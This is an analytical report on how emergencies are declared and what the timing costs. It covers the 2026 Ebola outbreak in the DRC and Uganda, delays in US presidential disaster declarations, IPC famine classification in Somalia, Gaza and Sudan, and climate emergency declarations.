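The rise from eight cases overstates how fast the outbreak grew, because the national laboratory had only just begun to identify the virus and had tested 13 samples. The Director-General warned in his declaration that the outbreak might be much larger than the count. Three days later, the DRC had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones. By 17 June, the WHO counted 896 confirmed cases there, and some of that increase must have come from laboratories confirming earlier infections.

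But there was also a lot of new transmission. The WHO reported a total of 2,124 by mid-July and 5,794 by 26 August. Confirmed cases doubled about every 26 days between 17 June and 26 August, then took 12 weeks to double again. The WHO attributed part of the August increase to wider testing and backlogs of old results, but it attributed the sustained rise to continued transmission.

The date of the declaration cannot explain the difference between the outbreaks in Uganda and the DRC. Both countries declared their outbreaks on the same day and were covered by the same PHEIC, but Uganda recorded only 20 confirmed cases and by 27 August had completed the 42 days of monitoring needed to end an outbreak. The WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee commended Uganda for rapidly controlling transmission and called the outbreak's growth in the DRC a matter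 of "grave concern".

The two countries did differ in how far the virus had spread. Uganda confirmed its first case on 15 May and its second the next day, both in travellers from the DRC, and 15 of its 20 cases were imported. Ugandan officials had informal advance notice of suspected cases in Ituri. They appointed an incident commander within three hours of the first confirmation and drew on emergency centres, mobile laboratories and response teams built up over nearly two decades of similar outbreaks. Of the 831 contacts they had identified by 8 July, six became infected. The government also postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people.

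Uganda's perfect 7-1-7 score may be too generous. Kayiwa and colleagues started the clock when the earliest confirmed patient crossed the border on 8 May, but it usually starts at the first symptoms. If that patient had fallen ill two days before crossing, Uganda would have missed the detection target. The alert came from a community leader on 14 May, three days after a private hospital in Kampala had admitted a patient with severe symptoms. Kayiwa and colleagues list low suspicion among clinicians as a recurring weakness, and acknowledge that workshop participants may have wanted to present the response favourably.

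### Why the epidemic kept growing in the DRC

The late start probably explains a good part of the growth. Infection Control Today's *The Price of Late Detection* (2026) describes a model that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published on 5 June. The model starts with one infection and simulates the chains of transmission that follow. The researchers varied the share of patients isolated before they can infect anyone from 20 to 95 per cent. Nobody knew the true number of deaths, so the researchers fitted the model to 50, 100 or 200 deaths by 24 May.

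Without intervention, each patient would infect an estimated 2.51 others, which is typical for Ebola. The high risk of a very large epidemic came almost entirely from the size of the outbreak when laboratories first confirmed it. Even in the version of the analysis with the fewest deaths, the estimated date of the first human infection was months before confirmation.

The starting size of an outbreak matters even when isolation works well. If each patient infects 2.51 others, the epidemic shrinks only if health workers isolate more than about 60 per cent of patients in time (1 − 1/2.51 ≈ 0.6). At 70 per cent, each patient infects about 0.75 others, and each current patient leads to about three more cases before the outbreak ends. An outbreak with 20 current patients would then add about 60 cases, and one with 400 would add about 1,200. At 50 per cent, each patient still infects about 1.25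 others, so the epidemic keeps growing however early the declaration came.

Health workers in the DRC were probably well short of 60 per cent. When the official count stood at 1,792, a senior WHO official said that 80 per cent of new patients in parts of the country were not on any contact list, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *WHO Official* (2026). By late August, teams were seeing 82 per cent of listed contacts each day, but following up listed contacts does not find patients who are missing from the list. In the three weeks before 17 November, 452 of 720 deaths occurred outside treatment centres, so many patients were still dying without the care and isolation those centres provide.

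The model leaves out conflict, which makes cases harder to find. Fighting in Ituri had displaced more than 100,000 people in the two months before the declaration. Insecurity kept response teams away from patients and obstructed the transport of lab samples, and in November the WHO called it the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Its effect is hard to separate from that of late detection, because the same conflict had restricted surveillance before anyone identified the virus. Mistrust also made cases harder to find. Daily Sabah's *Ebola response lags weeks behind as thousands remain untraced in DRC* quotes an aid worker who said that some patients were disappearing and that people were not reporting others.

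Vaccination is one of the main things a declaration might have sped up, but there was no approved vaccine against Bundibugyo. A trial of treatments began enrolling patients on 2 July, 46 days after the PHEIC declaration. On 27 August, 102 days after the declaration, health workers in some areas started receiving Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the Zaire species, although nobody knew whether it protected people against Bundibugyo. Uganda contained the virus without an approved vaccine, so the lack of one cannot be the whole explanation, though a vaccine matters more once there are too many contacts to trace.

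Money was also short. The WHO had released US$3.9 million from its contingency fund by 20 May, and in August it was still trying to close what it called critical funding gaps. A May 2026 article in Infection Control Today argues that years of underinvestment had already eroded surveillance and laboratories. *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro) compares development aid and outbreak response across four epidemics, with 2026 as the counter-example. Funding plausibly affected both detection and response, but four epidemics are too few to measure how much, especially since they also differed in virus and security.

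### What a slower declaration would have cost

Nobody observed the 2026 epidemic with a later declaration, and the closest comparison, the 2018–20 outbreak, is misleading. That outbreak affected the same part of the DRC, also during a conflict. The WHO took more than 11 months to declare a PHEIC, yet it puts the total at 3,317 cases, less than a third of the 2026 count. The lower total doesn't show that the delay helped, because responders in 2018–20 had a vaccine that worked against the virus they faced.

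Comparing more outbreaks might not solve the problem, because officials tend to declare quickly when an outbreak already looks dangerous. In 2026 the Director-General's reasons included clusters of unexplained deaths, infections in Uganda and signs that the true outbreak was much larger than the count. Fast declarations may therefore coincide with large epidemics even if each declaration does some good.

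To estimate the harm of waiting another month, a modeler would need to know how much the declaration increased the share of patients isolated in time. The CDC model varies that share directly and does not link it to the declaration. Both governments also declared outbreaks, the WHO sent staff and money, and Africa's public health agency declared a continental emergency on 18 May, all within days of each other. Even good data on isolation would not show which of these actions had increased the share.

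Much of the benefit may also have been outside the DRC, since a PHEIC is partly a warning to other countries. Between 18 May and 28 August, the WHO picked up 76 possible Ebola events in 23 countries and territories; investigators ruled out 70 and confirmed six. France completed its 42 days of monitoring after a single case, and Kenya and Nigeria, which had also confirmed cases, had begun theirs by November. Those countries may have recognised the disease sooner because of the declaration, or they may have had few infected travellers and enough laboratories to find them.

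## How long do US disaster declarations take?

Unlike a WHO declaration, a US president's disaster declaration releases money, and most federal disaster aid requires one. The average wait for a declaration was under two weeks for most of the period since 1989, but it has reached about a month and a half in President Donald Trump's second term.

### From damage to declaration

The Stafford Act, the main US law on disaster relief, makes federal aid available when a disaster is more than a state and its local governments can handle. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) administers the aid and describes the procedure in *How a Disaster Gets Declared*. The state first estimates the damage itself and asks FEMA's regional office for a joint assessment. Federal, state and local inspectors then survey the area.

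If the damage exceeds the state's resources, the governor can ask the president for a declaration. The governor must have activated the state's emergency plan and must promise to pay the state's share of the costs. FEMA's regional office reviews the request and sends a recommendation to headquarters, according to the agency's *Disaster Declaration Process*. FEMA then advises the president, who alone decides. Governors have 30 days from the incident to ask and 30 days to appeal a refusal, but the president has no deadline for answering.

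When a disaster is obviously severe, the governor can make an expedited request for a declaration before inspectors finish assessing the damage. These requests usually bring only emergency aid at first, and the state can seek more once the assessments are complete. Tennessee's governor made an expedited request six days after a winter storm began in January 2026, and Trump approved it nine days later, according to WWNO's *How long does it take to get FEMA assistance after a disaster?* (2026).

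The president can make two kinds of declaration. An emergency declaration can come before a storm arrives, if the governor shows that the state cannot meet urgent needs alone. It covers debris removal and protective work such as evacuation, often by providing federal staff, equipment and supplies. If the cost passes $5 million, the president must report to Congress. A major disaster declaration can come only after damage has occurred. It can also pay for permanent repairs to roads, public buildings and utilities, measures against future disasters, and aid to households. Mississippi received an emergency declaration on 24 January 2026, according to FEMA's *Mississippi; Amendment No. 1 to Notice of an Emergency Declaration* (2026). It received a major disaster declaration for the winter storm 13 days later.

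WWNO reports that just over a quarter of the 2,166 major disaster declarations since 1985 included aid to households, while 84 per cent included aid to public bodies.

Some help needs no federal declaration. FEMA can usually move supplies closer to a threatened area in advance, and governors have their own emergency powers. CBS News' *President approves disaster declaration for southwest Colorado areas damaged by flooding* (2026) reports that when floods began in Colorado on 22 October 2026, the governor verbally declared a state emergency and released state resources.

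### The per-person damage indicator

To judge whether a state can cope alone, FEMA divides the estimated cost of public assistance, such as clearing debris and repairing roads, by the state's population. FEMA has no equivalent indicator for aid to households, according to *Disaster Declaration Criteria*, a fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Norcross.

FEMA began using the indicator in 1986 and set it at $1 per resident, which it considered a reasonable contribution given average incomes at the time. It did not adjust the figure for inflation until 1999. For the 2025 fiscal year the indicator was $1.89, and Maryland had 6,177,224 residents at the 2020 census, according to the Maryland Department of Emergency Management's *FEMA PA Thresholds and Indicators FFY2025*. Maryland's threshold was therefore:

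6,177,224 × $1.89 ≈ $11.7 million

If a flood did $13 million of eligible damage in Maryland, or about $2.10 per resident, the state would pass the statewide indicator. At $8 million, or $1.30 per resident, it would not. But if all $8 million fell on Allegany County, which has 68,106 residents, the damage there would be about $117 per resident, well above the county indicator of $4.72. FEMA could still recommend a declaration because it also considers concentrated local damage. Its other factors include insurance and whether the state has had several recent disasters.

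The Stafford Act forbids refusing aid solely because of an arithmetic formula, and the president can depart from FEMA's advice. FEMA's *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020), a proposed rule, reports that 494 of the 589 major disasters declared between 2005 and 2014 exceeded the state indicator, so 95 were declared without exceeding it. FEMA concludes that exceeding the indicator is highly correlated with getting aid. But the count leaves out refused requests, so it cannot show how often requests that exceed the indicator are refused.

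### How long presidents take

The Associated Press (AP) has twice measured the time from a governor's request to the president's approval, using records going back to 1989. Lieb, Bates and colleagues (2025) published the first analysis, *Presidents are taking longer to approve disaster aid, AP analysis finds*, and Lieb and Wildeman (2026) updated it in *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*. The table combines the two analyses.

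| President | Average wait for approval | Approvals that took a month or more |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush, Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama | Under 2 weeks each | Under 10% |
| Trump, first term | About 3 weeks | About 25% |
| Biden | About 3 weeks (26 days in his last year) | About 25% |
| Trump, second term, to September 2025 | Almost 34 days | Not given |
| Trump, second term, to July 2026 | About a month and a half | 70% |

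The 2025 average covered more than two dozen approvals and the 2026 average about 65. For the overall average to rise that much, the approvals in between must have averaged around 50 days.

Approval times vary widely around the averages. In July 2025, Trump approved a request from Texas one day after floods there killed more than 100 people, while Michigan waited 67 days for aid after an ice storm. A former FEMA chief of staff, quoted by Sacks in *FEMA moved quickly to help Texas. These other states are still waiting*, said that even one day was slow for a disaster on the scale of the Texas floods and that past presidents had given verbal approval within minutes.

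AP counts only the time after a governor requests a declaration. Michigan and Oregon took about two months to submit requests after storms in March 2025, then waited about two more for approval. An analysis by the news outlet Tennessee Lookout, published by WWNO, instead measured the time from disaster to declaration. The median was 32 days for 1985 to 2025 but 67 days for the last five years of that period. FEMA's disaster database does not record when governors made their requests, so it cannot show how much of that time states took to ask and how much the federal government took to respond. Most of those five years fell under Biden, so the slowdown began before Trump returned to office.

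An average approval time also leaves out refused and pending requests. PolitiFact reports that 18 requests were pending on 28 January 2026, 11 of them for more than a month. By April, Arizona had waited nearly three months for an answer to its appeal over floods the previous September, according to WTOP's *Trump approves disaster requests for at least 7 states* (2026).

The measured wait for a declaration can also end before the president has decided on everything a state asked for. After floods in July 2026, Texas waited more than six weeks to hear that FEMA would help some local governments. Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won't help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026) reports that FEMA refused aid to households in October.

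People familiar with FEMA told Lieb and colleagues damage assessments had become more complex over the years. Disasters have also become more frequent, and the second Trump administration has cut FEMA's staff. The White House says Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than his predecessors did.

But careful review of each case does not easily explain why approvals arrive in batches. On 21 May 2025, Trump approved nine major disaster declarations for eight states, and most of the requests were more than a month old. The Spokesman-Review's *FEMA faces backlog of emergency aid requests as hurricane season nears*, from the same month, reports that 19 requests were pending one Thursday and that FEMA had processed ten by Friday morning, after pressure from governors and members of Congress. At least some of those requests had probably been waiting for a decision rather than for more evidence.

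### Politics or need?

Lieb and Wildeman found that in his second term, Trump has approved 80 per cent of requests from Republican governors and about 60 per cent from Democratic ones. He has approved more than three-quarters of requests from states that voted for him in 2024 and less than half from the rest. No other president since 1989 has had such a wide partisan gap. In his second term, Obama approved 87 per cent of requests from Democratic governors and 79 per cent from Republican ones, and his approval rate was the same for states that had voted for and against him. The White House denies that politics influences Trump's decisions.

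Trump has sometimes mentioned politics himself. When he announced $15.1 million for Indiana in July 2025, he called it a state "which I won BIG".

The percentages do not account for differences in need. A state that asks for help after smaller disasters should expect more refusals, whoever is president. The numbers are also small, with about 65 approvals and just over two dozen denials, and some of the denials concern the same disaster. In July 2026, Trump turned down requests from four Democratic-led states, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island, over one February snowstorm. If that storm did too little damage to qualify, a single judgement would explain all four denials.

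In his first term, Trump approved a larger share of requests from states that had opposed him than from states that had supported him. That makes it harder to explain the gap by lasting differences between states. If Democratic-leaning states always made weaker requests, their approval rate should have been lower in both terms. But the mix of disasters may have changed between terms, and so may the administration's view of what states should pay for themselves.

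Individual cases fit neither explanation neatly. Texas has a Republican governor who served on Trump's council on FEMA reform, yet FEMA refused aid to its households in 2026. Colorado, which has a Democratic governor, won approval for one flood that autumn but was refused entirely for the next flood, which the governor said had done more damage.

The approval rates are good grounds for suspicion, but they cannot show how much of the gap is political. A better test would be whether Democratic-led states were still refused more often when requests involved similar damage per resident. It would also help to know whether the president followed FEMA's recommendation on each request, but WWNO reports that the decision-making behind approvals is not public, which makes this difficult to check.

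### Waiting in Walthall County

On 15 March 2025, a tornado struck Tylertown in Walthall County, Mississippi. The governor asked for a major disaster declaration 17 days later, and Trump approved it 50 days after that, on 21 May. Lieb and colleagues describe what happened in the meantime.

The county spent about $700,000 clearing debris, then stopped for more than a month because it could not afford to continue without assurance that FEMA would repay it. Splintered trees and the remains of houses lay along the roads and attracted snakes and rodents. One resident, Buddy Anthony, had no insurance on his destroyed home and slept in his truck for weeks. FEMA eventually gave him $30,000.

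Other work went ahead without federal approval. Religious groups served food and put tarpaulins over damaged roofs, and neighbours cleared fallen trees with their own saws.

The declaration made it safe enough for the county to take out a multi-million-dollar loan and put its contractors back to work. No federal money had arrived yet, because FEMA repays local governments only after they have paid their bills.

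A community with savings can wait more easily. The night before the Tylertown tornado, another tornado hit Rolla, Missouri, and cut power to 80 per cent of the municipal utility's customers. The utility used its reserves to restore power within a couple of weeks, but its managers grew nervous as they waited for a declaration.

Charities and state programmes can fill part of the gap in aid to households. After the 2026 floods in Texas, a community foundation gave about $1.3 million to 947 households, or roughly $1,400 each. Hussey reports in *Florida emergency management director responds to FEMA delays* that a Florida resident whose home had flooded that November was approved for a $25,000 state housing grant while the federal request was still pending. Not every family would qualify for such a grant.

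### Proposals to change the trigger

In May 2026, a council appointed by Trump recommended making federal aid harder to get. According to the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change*, the council would raise the per-person indicator from $1.94 to $2.99 to make up for the inflation that FEMA ignored between 1986 and 1999. Maryland's threshold would then be about $18.5 million, so the hypothetical $13 million flood would fall well short. The council calculated that 29 per cent of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have fallen below the higher indicator, according to WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA* (2026). FEMA had proposed a similar increase in 2020.

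Supporters of a higher threshold argue that it would push states to prepare and save. A former FEMA administrator told AP that the declaration process had become an "easy button" for states. Texas's emergency chief told legislators that the state pays only 2 per cent of its $1.9 billion emergency response budget for 2027 from its own funds. Many state officials reply that they lack the money and staff to take over. A small rural area can also suffer badly from a flood that barely affects a statewide average.

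Raising the indicator would not by itself make the president decide sooner. It might reduce the number of requests, but it could also leave more states hoping for an exception. The council's proposal to require states to spend a minimum amount each year before they qualify would also change who can get help rather than how quickly the president decides.

CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026) reports that the council also suggested using metrics fixed in advance to trigger federal support. This could shorten the wait if support followed automatically once a disaster met the metrics, because the state would not need the president's signature. If the metrics only informed the president's decision, they would work much like the current indicator. Automatically refusing aid when a disaster fell short of the metrics might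 also require changing the Stafford Act, which bans denying aid by formula alone.

The council also wants to pay states within 30 days instead of reimbursing them later. CBS News counts the 30 days from the disaster, while Lieb and Wildeman count them from the declaration. If they start at the declaration, Walthall County could still have waited 67 days for the declaration before the 30 days began.

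A deadline for the president's decision would directly address that delay. Even a quick refusal would help, because a state cannot appeal until the president refuses its request, and it may put off other plans while it hopes for federal money.

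## How are slow crises such as famine and climate change declared, and what follows?

A tornado strikes on a known day, so we can count how long Walthall County waited for its declaration. Hunger and climate change have no such day because they worsen over months or decades, so someone has to choose the threshold at which they count as an emergency. A low threshold leaves time to act, though some crises will cross it and then ease without help, while a high one lets officials be sure of the emergency only after much of the harm has happened.

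Somalia's last famine has at least three possible starting dates. In the south and centre of the country, food security began to deteriorate in April 2010 and deaths rose above their usual level that October, according to *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013). Surveys in July 2011 showed a famine, and the UN declared one on 20 July. The declaration came 15 months, nine months or a few weeks after the onset, depending on which date is used.

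### The famine criteria

The threshold for famine comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies and aid organisations that began in Somalia in 2004. Its analysts sort areas into five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. IPC (2024) sets three criteria for famine. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an imaginary district of 100,000 people, including 20,000 children under five.

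| Criterion | Famine threshold | In the imaginary district |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 20% of households have an extreme lack of food | About 20,000 people |
| Child malnutrition | 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished | 6,000 children |
| Deaths from hunger, or from hunger and disease together | 2 per 10,000 people a day, or 4 per 10,000 young children | 20 people a day, or 8 young children |

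Famine is a classification for areas. A starving household is classified as in "Catastrophe", the household version of Phase 5, even if too few of its neighbours are starving for the area to be classified as in Famine.

Analysts classify a famine "with solid evidence" if they have clear evidence on all three criteria. If they have clear evidence on only two, they can classify a famine "with reasonable evidence", provided they judge that the third threshold has probably been reached. FEWS NET (2024), the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network, explains that this weaker category, then called "Famine Likely", lets the IPC warn about places where data are limited.

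The Famine Review Committee, a group of independent experts, must review every famine classification. A country's own analysts, the IPC's global staff or any of the IPC's partner organisations can also request a review. By contrast, only the Director-General can convene the WHO's Emergency Committee.

The IPC publishes the classification, but governments or UN agencies declare the famine. A declaration obliges nobody to send food or money. The IPC also issues two kinds of warning. A famine projection means famine is the most likely outcome, while a "risk of famine" means famine is not the most likely outcome but has a realistic chance of occurring if events go worse than expected.

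### Late by construction

The death criterion makes a famine finding late even when everyone works quickly. Survey teams usually ask households who has died in the past three months or so. If the answers in the imaginary district average two deaths per 10,000 people a day, about 1,800 people have died in 90 days. At the rates Checchi and Robinson estimate for southern and central Somalia without the emergency, between 450 and 720 people would have died. So by the time the survey can confirm that the criterion has been met, there have been more than 1,000 extra deaths.

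Averaging over three months adds to the delay. If the death rate climbs steadily from one to three per 10,000 during the survey period, the average is two, but the actual rate passed two about six weeks before the period ended.

In Somalia, deaths also followed the signs of a drought crisis by a few months, according to *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Families first exhaust their ways of coping, then eat too little. Malnourished children become more vulnerable to measles, cholera and other infections, and many of the deaths come at that stage.

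A criterion based on deaths separates famine from severe hunger that people are surviving, and it gives the word "famine" a meaning that a government can't easily dismiss. But the IPC admits that "many people will have died by the time a famine is declared." The reasonable-evidence rule reduces the delay a little because analysts don't have to wait for a complete mortality survey, but they must still believe that people are already dying at the threshold rate.

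### Somalia in 2011

Somalia's 2011 famine followed a long drought and the poorest harvests since the famine of 1992–93, at a time when food prices were rising and humanitarian aid was falling. Checchi and Robinson write that FEWS NET and the UN's food security unit for Somalia detected the emergency in good time. But Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for the country, later told UN News that the warnings that began with the drought in 2010 "did not trigger sufficient early action" (*Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*).

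In July 2011, survey teams completed 16 nutrition and mortality surveys in southern Somalia, according to *Famine in Somalia* (2012). The UN declared famine in parts of the south on 20 July and added more regions over the next two months. ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* (2013) describes very low levels of aid before the declaration and a large rise in September and October. The UN declared the famine over in February 2012.

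Checchi and Robinson estimate that 258,000 more people died between October 2010 and April 2012 than would have died without the emergency. That was 4.6 per cent of the population, and about half of those deaths were among children under five. The estimate depends on what death rate counts as normal in a country that had been in crisis for years, and their alternative baselines lower it to as little as 143,000.

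Many of these deaths came before the declaration. UN News reported a peak of about 30,000 excess deaths a month from May to August 2011, so roughly 80,000 people died between the start of May and 20 July. At least another 80,000 died between 20 July and the end of October. The remaining deaths, roughly 100,000, occurred partly before May and partly after October, so between 30 and 70 per cent of all the deaths came before the declaration. An official at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which helped to commission the study, estimated the share at about half.

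Lazzarini said that "we could have done more before famine was declared". The Independent's *Somalia* drew on this statement but reported something slightly different, that the UN had admitted its late declaration cost lives. The declaration came in the same month as the surveys that justified it, so the analysts can hardly have delayed it much. But donors and agencies had already had warnings for a year, and they could have acted on these without a declaration.

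A famine declaration could raise money for food, but it could not remove every obstacle to delivering it. Al-Shabab, the armed group that held much of southern Somalia, banned food aid in its territory, according to Global News' *New report estimates Somali famine killed 260,000 people*. The United States listed al-Shabab as a terrorist organisation, and Charity & Security Network notes that this created legal problems for aid groups working there.

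Years of hunger had also changed what outsiders considered alarming. In The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia*, Chris Hillbruner of FEWS NET described a "normalization of crisis", saying the world had come to accept levels of malnutrition in southern Somalia that it would not have accepted elsewhere. A fixed threshold is useful here because it doesn't change as people get used to high malnutrition.

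### Somalia in 2017 and 2022

When the rains failed again in 2016, the response began before there was a famine. The governments of Puntland and Somaliland, in northern Somalia, declared emergencies that year, according to *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018*. Seal, Checchi and colleagues (2017) report in *A weak health response is increasing the risk of excess mortality* that by mid-2017 the UN had launched an appeal to prevent a famine, but they warn that health care was lagging behind food aid.

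World Peace Foundation (2025), a research organisation that tracks famine reviews, lists a famine projection for Somalia in January 2017 and two "risk of famine" findings in 2022. The IPC's factsheet lists a famine projection for 2022 as well. The committee did not find a famine under way in either crisis.

The table compares the three emergencies. The figures for 2010–12 cover only the south and centre, while the later ones cover the whole country.

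| Period | Famine classified? | Excess deaths | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 to April 2012 | Yes, in July 2011 | 258,000 | About 13,600 |
| January 2017 to June 2019 | No | 79,600 | About 2,700 |
| January 2022 to June 2024 | No | 71,100 | About 2,400 |

The monthly toll in both later crises was less than a fifth of that in the earlier one, even though the population had grown. Aid arriving sooner probably explains some of the difference, and Ouchtar and colleagues call the 2017 response more proactive. But the droughts were not identical, and al-Shabab had lost a lot of territory since 2011. The estimates are also uncertain, with the one for 2017–19 ranging from 8,200 to 129,600.

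About 150,000 people died in two crises that were never officially classified as famines. In camps for displaced people in Mogadishu, surveys in 2022–23 found that just after people arrived, the death rate was 2.3 per 10,000 people a day, and 5.2 per 10,000 among young children. Both rates exceed the famine threshold for deaths, but that alone is not enough for a famine classification. A donor who looked only for the word "famine" would have missed both crises, which may be the main danger of making one classification so famous.

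### Gaza and the argument over data

The IPC's analysts work from evidence that governments and armed groups can dispute or obstruct. In Gaza, Israel has rejected their findings repeatedly.

The Famine Review Committee projected an imminent famine in northern Gaza in March 2024, but in June it found only a risk of famine across the territory, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2024). Between those two findings, the committee declined to accept a FEWS NET analysis of the north. In December 2024, the United States pushed for the withdrawal of another famine warning for the north. Israel blocked almost all aid from early March to mid-May 2025, and on 22 August the IPC confirmed a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City.

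The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* counts 522 days from the first evidence of famine to that finding. The count probably overstates the delay, since it starts in March 2024, when the committee was projecting a famine rather than observing one. By June 2024 the outlook had improved enough for the committee to lower the warning.

Deaths were the hardest criterion to document. The August report recorded at least 271 deaths from hunger-related causes in Gaza. In a population of half a million, the famine threshold would be about 100 deaths a day. The recorded hunger deaths could not have met it alone, so the finding depended on other evidence about deaths. The IPC's rules allow such evidence because recording systems collapse in wars, but it gives a government that wants to reject the finding an obvious point to challenge.

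Israel accepted that there was a food shortage but denied that there was a famine. Since then, it has objected mostly about aid deliveries. COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza, said the IPC's July 2026 report ignored its data on how much aid was entering. COGAT also called the methodology flawed, according to *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* (Halabi, 2026). Israel's foreign ministry says that more than 1.8 million tons of food entered Gaza between October 2025 and July 2026.

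Even if that figure is right, it does not settle the question, because it measures how much food crosses the border, while the IPC's criteria concern the share of children who are malnourished. COGAT itself accuses Hamas of looting aid, which is a reason not to assume that deliveries reach families. Still, the two measurements have moved together over time, as expected.

After the ceasefire of October 2025, more aid entered Gaza and hunger eased. In December the IPC found that no area was still in famine, though TRT World's *Gaza famine risk eases briefly, nearly 2M still face hunger crisis* reported that more than 100,000 people had still been in Catastrophe that autumn. By July 2026 the IPC had classified all five governorates in Phase 3 and described acute malnutrition as at acceptable levels, according to The Korea Times' *Despite improved food security in Gaza, gains remain fragile*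 (2026). About 1.2 million people, or 59 per cent of the population, still faced crisis levels of hunger or worse (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements*).

The outlook in November 2026 was worse. The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East due to conflict* (2026) reports a projection of 1.4 million people at crisis level or worse in the second half of the year, and a warning that the share could reach 90 per cent if supplies were interrupted.

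The IPC withdrew its August finding four months later, which is good evidence against the charge that it set out to condemn Israel. An organisation with that aim would have had little reason to report the recovery. The withdrawal does not prove that the August finding was right.

### Sudan and the places nobody can survey

In Sudan, the larger problem is missing data. In July 2024, more than 15 months into the war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher in North Darfur. It suspected similar conditions in nearby camps.

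The IPC later found famine in El Fasher itself and in Kadugli, a besieged town in South Kordofan. TRT World reported that both were in famine by September 2025, but the IPC published the result in November, after the RSF had captured El Fasher and massacred civilians there. Analysts thought conditions in the besieged town of Dilling were similar to Kadugli's, but they could not classify it because they had no data.

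In December 2025, surveyors found that 52.9 per cent of young children in Um Baru, in North Darfur, were acutely malnourished, nearly twice the famine threshold. The rate in neighbouring Kernoi was about 34 per cent. UN News' *Sudan* (2026) reports that the IPC issued an alert in February but stressed that the alert was not a famine classification. In June, the IPC listed both places among 14 areas at risk of famine, according to Pan-African News Wire's *19.5 Million Sudanese Face Acute Food Insecurity as Famine Risk Grows* (2026).

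The same thing happened in October 2026. In two camps in South Darfur, surveys found acute malnutrition rates of 38 and 30.8 per cent, along with severe hunger and high death rates. According to UN News, the Famine Review Committee said there was too little survey data for a full analysis. A month later, the UN food agencies FAO and the World Food Programme (WFP) said 13 areas of Sudan were at risk of famine through January 2027.

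An area may have no famine finding because it is better off than areas that have one, or because it is too dangerous for surveyors to enter. This is a serious flaw in a trigger that depends on measurement, because a siege that cuts off food also keeps surveyors out. The IPC's alerts are a sensible way around this, since they let analysts publish one alarming figure without waiting for the other two, but they carry less weight than a famine finding.

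Even the word "famine" has not brought in enough money. Zeteo's *Famine Conditions Spread in Sudan Amid World's Worst Hunger Crisis* reports that the United States provided nearly 44 per cent of Sudan's aid in 2024, and that roughly 80 per cent of the community kitchens closed when the US development agency stopped paying. By 8 October 2026, the year's humanitarian appeal was less than half funded. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) reports that food and nutrition funding for the five places of highest concern, including Sudan and Somalia, fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025. All five were repeatedly rated at that level of concern during those years.

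The famine findings have not led to better access for aid either. Attackers fired on two trucks under contract to WFP on 2 and 3 October 2026 and killed at least one person. The findings have not overcome a war and a collapse in donors' budgets, though aid might have been even scarcer without them.

### Paying on a forecast

If famine findings come too late, one answer is to release money before anyone is starving. Under forecast-based funding, also called anticipatory action, donors and agencies agree in advance which forecast to use, how much money to release and what to spend it on. They release the money when the forecast crosses an agreed level, such as a given chance of failed rains, so nobody has to decide under pressure whether the crisis is real. Families might receive cash before prices rise, or farmers might receive drought-resistant seed before planting.

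Acting on drought forecasts means spending some money on droughts that never come. Suppose it costs $10 million to protect a district early and $30 million to rescue it later. Acting early is then cheaper on average if the forecast is right more than one time in three, even before counting the lives saved. Drought forecasts can be useful at that level of accuracy, but a famine finding has to be right nearly every time to keep its authority.

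El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall around the world, was gaining strength in late 2026. FAO and WFP plan to protect 9 million people in 22 countries before its worst effects arrive. The National reports that this El Niño could push 49 million more people into acute hunger by the end of 2027, more than five times the number the plan would protect.

Ouchtar and colleagues evaluated what early action achieved in Somalia, looking at the whole early-warning effort rather than a single fund. They combined 496 household surveys with data on drought, disease and admissions for malnutrition to estimate monthly deaths in each district. Deaths rose a few months after the first signs of drought, which suggests that earlier action has real value. But the death toll in 2022–24 was about the same as in 2017–19, even though data, coordination and the speed of the response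 had all improved.

The researchers conclude that technical improvements alone were not enough. That seems fair, but they could not get reliable data on who received food, cash or health care, so they cannot show how many people would have died without the aid. A forecast fund depends on the same roads, clinics and security as any other aid, so it can release money months earlier and still fail in a district that al-Shabab or the RSF controls.

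### The climate emergency declarations

Climate change is slower than any famine, and no body classifies it in phases. Governments have decided for themselves when to call it an emergency. The council of Darebin, in Melbourne, was the first local government to do so, in December 2016. The largest wave came after mid-2019, following a UN scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, when more than 900 local governments declared an emergency within a few months. Bailey counts over 1,948 local authorities in 34 countries that have done so. In the UK, more than 69 per cent of councils have declared one, according to IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action*, and so has the national parliament.

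Most declarations only set a target and promise a plan. The authorities that Bailey counts have started planning to cut their emissions, or to reach net zero by 2050 or earlier. At net zero, a place removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers, notes that no clear law requires UK councils to tackle climate change, so a council that misses its own target usually hasn't broken the law.

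*What next for local government climate emergency declarations*, an interview study in London, found that people involved in the declarations saw them as statements of intent, political gestures and ways to stimulate local action. Much of the disagreement about whether declarations work comes from judging them all by only one of these purposes.

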